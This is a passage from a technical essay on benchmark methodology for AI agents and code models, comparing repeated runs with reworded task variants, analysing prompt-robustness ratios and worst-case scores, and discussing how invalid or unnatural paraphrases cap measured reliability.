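If the rewrites have no effect, both shares have the same expected value, however erratic the agent is. Mahmud and colleagues' design, with 20 runs on each side, already provides the data for this comparison.

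The comparison can also detect an effect that the average misses. Suppose every task resembles the example above, where the agent always succeeds on half the possible versions and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. The benchmark's original version of each task is one of these, chosen at random. The agent then averages 80% on both originals and variants, so the average shows no drop. But it passes all 20 runs of the original on half the tasks, those whose original version it always solves, and passes all of 20 different variants on only about 1% of tasks.

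| | Original code, repeated | Variants, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Two successes out of two | 68% | 64% |
| 20 successes out of 20 | 50% | 1% |

The 4-point gap for two attempts equals σ², the variance between variants. Repeated runs of the original therefore give the information about consistency that single runs of the variants lack, if the original is a typical version.

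The comparison needs many tasks. If an agent's success rate fell from 95% to 93% on each of 28 tasks, the expected drop would be 2 points in the average, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and 12 points in the all-20 score, with a standard error of about 12 points. The all-20 comparison would therefore need about twice as many tasks to detect the effect equally well. Researchers can reduce the noise by requiring five successes instead of 20 and averaging the score over every choice of five from the 20 recorded runs.

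### How much reliability repeated runs remove

An agent's score can vary greatly between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third, although the software started in the same state each time. If the third run had used a reworded request, the new wording would have seemed to explain the drop.

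Bjarnason and colleagues measured such variation on a much larger scale, with 60,000 runs. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The scores of an agent's best and worst complete passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Because each task has ten runs, their data also show what an all-five rule does without any variants.

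| Agent | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 loses more than 14 points when it has to solve the same task five times. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model trained specifically for such tasks, loses almost 19. A benchmark with five reworded versions of each task could show the same drops from repetition alone, which would look like strong sensitivity to wording.

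If Devstral-2's success rates follow a Beta distribution that matches the first and last columns, it would solve about 40% of tasks in all of 20 runs. The distribution seems to describe the tasks fairly well, since it gives at least one success in five runs for 77% of tasks, close to the measured 76.2%. An all-20 score of 40% on rewritten code would therefore be no evidence against this agent.

Agents need repeated runs even at temperature zero. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, agents' scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings, unlike ReCode's greedy results. Small differences in how the hardware performs and orders calculations can change which word is most probable, and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones.

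In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at zero temperature on a task in Django, a Python web framework, produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched within a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

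Such cases make it hard to interpret a single failure on a variant. A rewrite can change the outcome without making the task harder, as with ReCode's changes of naming style, and so can running the same task again. Only a difference in failure rate between the original and rewritten tasks shows that the rewrite matters.

Detecting small differences in average success also takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement between two agents requires about 9 complete passes per agent, and a 1-point improvement requires 36. Several of the drops in *A Jagged Frontier* are this small, which helps explain why only 6 of the 16 were statistically significant.

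### Princeton's prompt robustness

Rewording the request instead of the code leads to the same choice between averaging and requiring every success. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of agent reliability supplied the consistency measure in earlier sections, use a ratio of averages:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. The tasks come from GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning, and from the airline part of τ-bench. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They planned five runs of each original task, so the design has as many repetitions as rewordings, which the comparison in the previous section requires.

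Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes current results for 15 agents. Their prompt robustness, averaged over GAIA and τ-bench, ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. The table combines these averages with figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's GAIA value is calculated from its average and its τ-bench result.

| Agent | Average accuracy | Prompt robustness, GAIA | Prompt robustness, τ-bench | Average |
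|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | about 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Rabanser and colleagues find that agents differ more in how they handle reworded requests than in how they handle technical faults. Most agents coped well when tools failed or returned data in a different format, with ratios close to 1. They consider this counterintuitive, since a reworded request seems a smaller disturbance than a broken tool.

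Rewording can change the results on individual tasks and still leave the ratio at 1, because losses and gains can cancel out. In ReCode's test of naming styles, this formula would give CodeGen-16B-mono a 1, although the model failed 34 tasks with the new names that it had solved with the original ones. A worst-case score over the two styles would count those 34 tasks as failures.

Capping the ratio at 1 also hides gains. An agent that did better on the reworded tasks, perhaps because the original wording was unusually difficult for it, would get the same ratio as an agent whose performance did not change. The cap also lowers the average ratio for agents that are unaffected by wording, because their measured ratios would vary around 1 by chance and the formula reduces any value above 1 to 1.

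In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 has a perfect prompt robustness ratio of 1.000, but this doesn't show how many tasks it solved every time. Its accuracy is 79.5% and its outcome consistency is 0.829. These two figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, fewer than the five runs that the paper describes. With three runs, a task with mixed outcomes has a consistency of one ninth, so 0.829 means that exactly five tasks had mixed outcomes. An accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 runs, so GPT-5.5 must have solved either 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks (69% or 73%) every time.

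A similar calculation isn't possible for the rewordings, because the page gives only the ratio. The bounds in the section on the number of variants show that an average near 80% over five versions constrains the worst-case score only loosely, so reliability could fall considerably even with a ratio of 1.

An agent that fails most tasks can also have a high ratio. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy is only 20.5% but prompt robustness is again 1.000. Rabanser and colleagues designed the ratio this way to measure reliability separately from ability. A company choosing an agent needs the accuracy as well, while a worst-case score combines reliability and ability.

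Low ratios can be uncertain too. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a prompt robustness of 0.872, which implies 52.6% accuracy on the reworded tasks. If the reworded tasks were run as many times as the originals, the variation between repeated runs suggests a standard error of about 0.07 for the ratio, which puts it less than two standard errors below 1.

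The tracker also records a correction to the formula for outcome consistency. In an early version of the study, the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed outcomes. Tasks that always succeeded or always failed still received 1, so the published value was the agreement rate over repeated runs. Under the old formula, GPT-5.5's τ-bench result would be 21 out of 26, or 0.808. The correction makes a small difference for this agent, but it would make a much larger one for an agent that failed only one run in five on many tasks.

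### Repeated runs at several levels of rewording

A single score can also combine repeated runs and rewordings. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task at a given level of rewording and a given rate of tool failures. The experiments used two runs and three levels of rewording. The first level was the original request. The second replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats or reordered the requirements. The third added paraphrasing, irrelevant details and user corrections partway through.

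For Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% at the first level to 88.1% at the third. These figures are shares of individual runs, although the benchmark's definition requires both runs to succeed. Each level has 160 runs (20 tasks × two agent designs × two tool-failure rates × two repetitions), so the percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes. At the third level, between 76% and 88% of the 80 pairs of runs must have succeeded both times.

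Even the score for pairs would differ from a worst-case score over variants, because an agent could pass it by succeeding twice with one reworded request. The pair score therefore measures reliability at a given level of difficulty, while a worst-case score measures whether the agent still succeeds when the wording changes.

The benchmark is also very small. Each task has eight runs per level, so two tasks that went from always succeeding to almost always failing could account for all 14 additional failures. Half the runs at each level also included tool failures, and both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

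## Whether the variants really are equivalent

Worst-case scoring assumes that a good model could solve every variant. But a paraphrase may drop a condition or change the task, and a model that follows it faithfully then fails the check. One such flaw among 20 variants lowers a task's average score by at most 5 percentage points, but it reduces the score to zero if credit requires solving every variant.

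### The ceiling set by invalid variants

Suppose a share e of all variants is invalid, these variants are spread randomly across tasks, and every model fails them. A perfect model would then pass all s variants of a task with probability (1 − e)ˢ, which is the highest possible expected worst-case score. The highest possible expected average score would be 1 − e.

| Invalid variants | Ceiling, average score | Ceiling, s = 5 | Ceiling, s = 10 | Ceiling, s = 38 |
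|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 2% |

The last column uses the number of docstring versions per task in ReCode. Invalid variants also shrink the gaps between strong models. If two models would score 90% and 80% on valid variants alone, an invalid share of 10% with s = 5 would lower their scores to about 53% and 47%.

The true loss is usually smaller, partly because a vague original tends to produce several bad paraphrases, so invalid variants cluster in the same tasks. If 10% of variants are invalid but they all belong to the same 10% of tasks, the highest possible worst-case score stays at 90% however many variants each task has. But if every task is reworded in the same ten ways and one of them always breaks the task, 10% of variants are still invalid, yet every task has an impossible variant and the highest possible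 score is zero.

Models may also solve an invalid variant anyway, for instance because the examples in the prompt supply the missing detail. If they solve a random half of the invalid variants, an invalid share of 10% has the same effect as one of 5%, and the ceiling at s = 5 is 77% instead of 59%.

### Three audits by human readers

Wang and colleagues had five software engineers compare 150 pairs of original and altered ReCode prompts. The engineers judged whether each change exactly preserved the meaning, slightly changed it or totally changed it. At least three of the five chose "exactly preserved" for 90% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.66 on HumanEval and 0.46 on MBPP, so the engineers often differed over what counts as a slight change.

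If the remaining 10% of docstring versions were all unsolvable and spread at random across the tasks, only about 3 of the 164 HumanEval tasks would be solvable in all 38 versions. CodeGen-16B-mono, a weak model by current standards, passed all 38 versions of 21 tasks. Many of the docstrings whose meaning changed must therefore have still allowed a correct solution, or been concentrated in a few tasks.

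The second audit, in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, November 2026), concerns agents that do household jobs in a text-based simulation. The researchers reworded 226 instructions, such as "put a book in sidetable", in 29 ways each. Before any agent had attempted the 6,554 rewordings, three annotators from the research group judged whether 328 of them were equivalent to the originals, without knowing which answer would favor the benchmark. All three accepted 289. The researchers then checked the 39 disputed rewordings against the objects in the simulation and accepted 30 more, for a total of 319 (97.3%).

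The other nine had replaced a word with an ambiguous or obscure one, such as "love apple" for tomato or "cackleberry" for egg. Kim, Song and colleagues kept them because they are real synonyms, and they wanted to test understanding of rare words as well as common ones. Keeping them has little effect on an average over all the paraphrases. But the examples they give all replace an object's name, which happens in only 10 of the 29 kinds of rewording. If all nine do this, they make up about 8% of the paraphrases with replaced names, and many tasks could fail under a worst-case score that includes several such paraphrases.

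Still, flaws at this rate cannot explain the agents' results. One 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 87% of instructions that added a word to the object's name but only 12% of those that replaced the name. Models of this size matched the replaced names to the right objects almost 80% of the time when they could choose from a complete list, so the agents could mostly identify the objects from the new names but did not act on them.

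The highest rejection rate comes from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), a study of robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One author labeled 240 paraphrases that had already passed an automatic filter, without seeing their types, and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. A paraphrase counted as equivalent only if a robot doing exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said.

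The rates of 10%, 3% and 32% can't be used to rank the three sets of variants by quality, because the judges answered different questions. The robot study used a very strict standard and relied on one person who knew its hypotheses.

That study also shows how far a ceiling can be from the real scores. In one group of ten tasks, only two had three paraphrases that the author considered equivalent. If policies had always failed on the flawed paraphrases, none could have passed all three paraphrases more than 20% of the time. But with the three paraphrases, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.8%, 95.6% and 96.2% of 500 starting situations. It therefore passed all three in at least 87.6% of the situations, which is the figure if no two failures fell on the same one.

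OpenVLA-OFT could solve flawed paraphrases of these ten tasks because it hardly needed the instruction. The tasks differ mainly in which of two black bowls the robot should pick up, and the model succeeded 74% of the time even when given another task's instruction. In a different group of tasks, where only the instruction specifies what to do, its success rate fell by 17.3 points on paraphrases judged to change the task and by 8.6 points on the equivalent ones.

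### Filters that use another model

Reading thousands of variants is slow, so many benchmarks have a second model screen them. In the robot study, Claude Opus 5 wrote the paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 5 judged them, with strict instructions to reject any added, missing or changed detail. Li and colleagues also required a similarity of at least 0.55 between the original and the paraphrase, measured by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the two lists. Of about 2,000 candidates, the judge rejected 115 and the similarity threshold removed 3, or about 6% in total, but the author later rejected 32% of the labeled paraphrases that had passed both checks.

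Embedding similarity is a poor test of equivalence. The judge rejected one paraphrase because it had the robot drop an object instead of placing it carefully, yet its similarity to the original was 0.93. In ReCode, the same embedding model gave a similarity of only 0.21 for the function names `interperse` and `intErpErse`, which differ only in capitals, so a threshold of 0.55 would reject this harmless change but keep the faulty paraphrase.

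The choice of model that writes the paraphrases can matter even more. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B's paraphrases were equivalent to the original 96% of the time, compared with 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. With five variants per task, these rates would limit the worst-case score to 82%, 29% and 9% if flawed paraphrases were spread randomly across tasks and always caused failure. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency is little evidence of equivalence.

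A simple program can do part of the equivalence check for some changes. *AgentDiff* (2026), a study of how agents respond to altered questions, uses a small model to judge paraphrases and synonyms. It uses a program to check that every number, currency symbol, unit and question word is still there after a change of layout or sentence order. The program catches a lost number but misses a reordering that changes which item "the second one" refers to.

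The score at which a judge accepts a variant as equivalent also needs to suit the scoring rule. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call software tools, had GPT-5.4 rate 196 altered texts from 1 to 5, and reports the share that scored 2 or lower as its measure of bad variants. This measure leaves out texts that scored 3, which keep the same intent but make a parameter or constraint ambiguous. Such texts might be acceptable when results are averaged, but under the all-variants rule an ambiguous parameter can make the model fail the whole task.

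### Running the same tests before and after

Rewritten code allows a more objective check, because researchers can run it. A rewrite preserves behavior if, for every possible input, it returns the same value or raises the same error as the original, has the same side effects, and stops only when the original would. Nobody can try every input, so researchers run the project's test suite on both versions and compare the results test by test.

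Mahmud and colleagues checked their rewrites of SWE-bench projects this way on SymPy (a mathematics library), sqlfluff (a checker for database queries) and xarray (a library for labeled data), which have almost 43,000 tests between them. They applied one of their 14 transformations everywhere it fitted in a project, ran all the tests, and repeated this for each transformation. None of the test results changed.

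Mahmud and colleagues note that this is not a proof, because the tests cover only some of the possible behavior. For example, if a rewrite changes what happens when a list is empty and no test uses an empty list, the test results will still match. A transformation could also be safe in these three projects but break code in another project that uses a pattern these three lack. The researchers did not rerun the tests on each variant they gave to the agents, because they reasoned that if each change preserves behavior, a series of such changes does too. This is correct, but if they were wrong about one transformation, any variant that uses it may not be equivalent to the original.

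A person or another model has to read a reworded request to judge whether it is equivalent to the original, because running code can't settle this. Unit tests check a program against the original docstring, however the new one is worded. If a paraphrase changes "at least four characters" to "more than four", a program that follows the paraphrase fails the tests.

### Should unnatural variants count?

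A variant can be equivalent to the original and still be something no user would write. ReCode's engineers also rated 300 original and altered prompts, mixed together, for naturalness. The average fell from 0.92 for the originals to 0.75 for altered HumanEval prompts and 0.80 for altered MBPP prompts, mainly because of typing errors and misplaced capitals. Most engineers rated the random capitals as possible but rare. Of the random docstring changes, random capitals also hurt CodeGen-16B-mono most on HumanEval.

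*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen et al., 2024) argues that unnatural variants mislead researchers into fixing weaknesses that hardly matter in practice. Ten developers judged more than 1,000 rewrites of faulty Java programs, all meant to preserve behavior, and considered 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. One unnatural rewrite renamed the variable `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. Natural rewrites made up only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness in the program repair tools, and the comparison between tools changed considerably when the researchers left out the rest.

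The problem persists with natural code. In the same figures, natural rewrites caused slightly less than their share of the failures, but they still changed the tools' results on 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the tool.

The case for unnatural variants is that they show what a model relies on. If a model completes a function correctly only when its variables have helpful names, random names will expose this, even though no programmer would choose them. Mahmud and colleagues combine ordinary refactorings with stress tests such as dead code, because a model that understands what a program does should handle both. The robot study's strangest test gave the policy an instruction for a different task. It was also the study's most informative test of whether the policy was using the instruction at all, which ordinary paraphrases could not show.

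Both arguments are sound, but they support different scores. Unnatural variants are useful for diagnosis, but a score meant to predict users' experience should leave them out or give them little weight. An average can weight each variant by how often users write that way. The all-variants rule has no such weights, so a failure on a wording that one user in 10,000 would choose counts as much as a failure on the most common wording.

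### What real users write

*NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 52 people who had used language models to write code. Participants saw examples of 25 kinds of change to a prompt and said whether each could happen in real use. "Yes" was the most common answer for 18 kinds, with support ranging from 50% for repeated words to 96% for synonyms. More than 70% rejected each of the four kinds that replaced or scrambled characters at random, although earlier robustness tests had used them. Most also rejected inserting a synonym beside the original word, as in "find discover", which is one of ReCode's ten docstring transformations.

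A realistic kind of change can still produce unrealistic prompts. When Chen and colleagues automated the 18 accepted kinds, only 21% of the synonym replacements in HumanEval and 41% of those in MBPP looked natural. ReCode's synonym tool has the same weakness, and in one example it turns "a string" into "a chain". Chen and colleagues corrected the faulty prompts by hand before testing six code models from 2022 and 2023. Even with these corrections, scores fell by about 5% to 6% on average and by 21% at most.

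In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) analyzed 718 logged opening requests from developers to coding agents. About 88% of the requests contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. The requests were also casual 87% of the time, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match these habits and kept the original tests. The average success rate across seven models fell by 6.4 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Changing only the style had small effects that differed between models, while missing information mattered more. For bug reports, stating the desired behavior raised success by about 8 points.

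Real requests differ from benchmark tasks most often by being shorter, and an equivalence check ought to reject variants shortened in this way. A short request can allow several reasonable repairs, while the tests may accept only the one specified in the full description. Using such requests as variants would make a benchmark more realistic, but an agent could then fail because it lacked information rather than because it was sensitive to wording.
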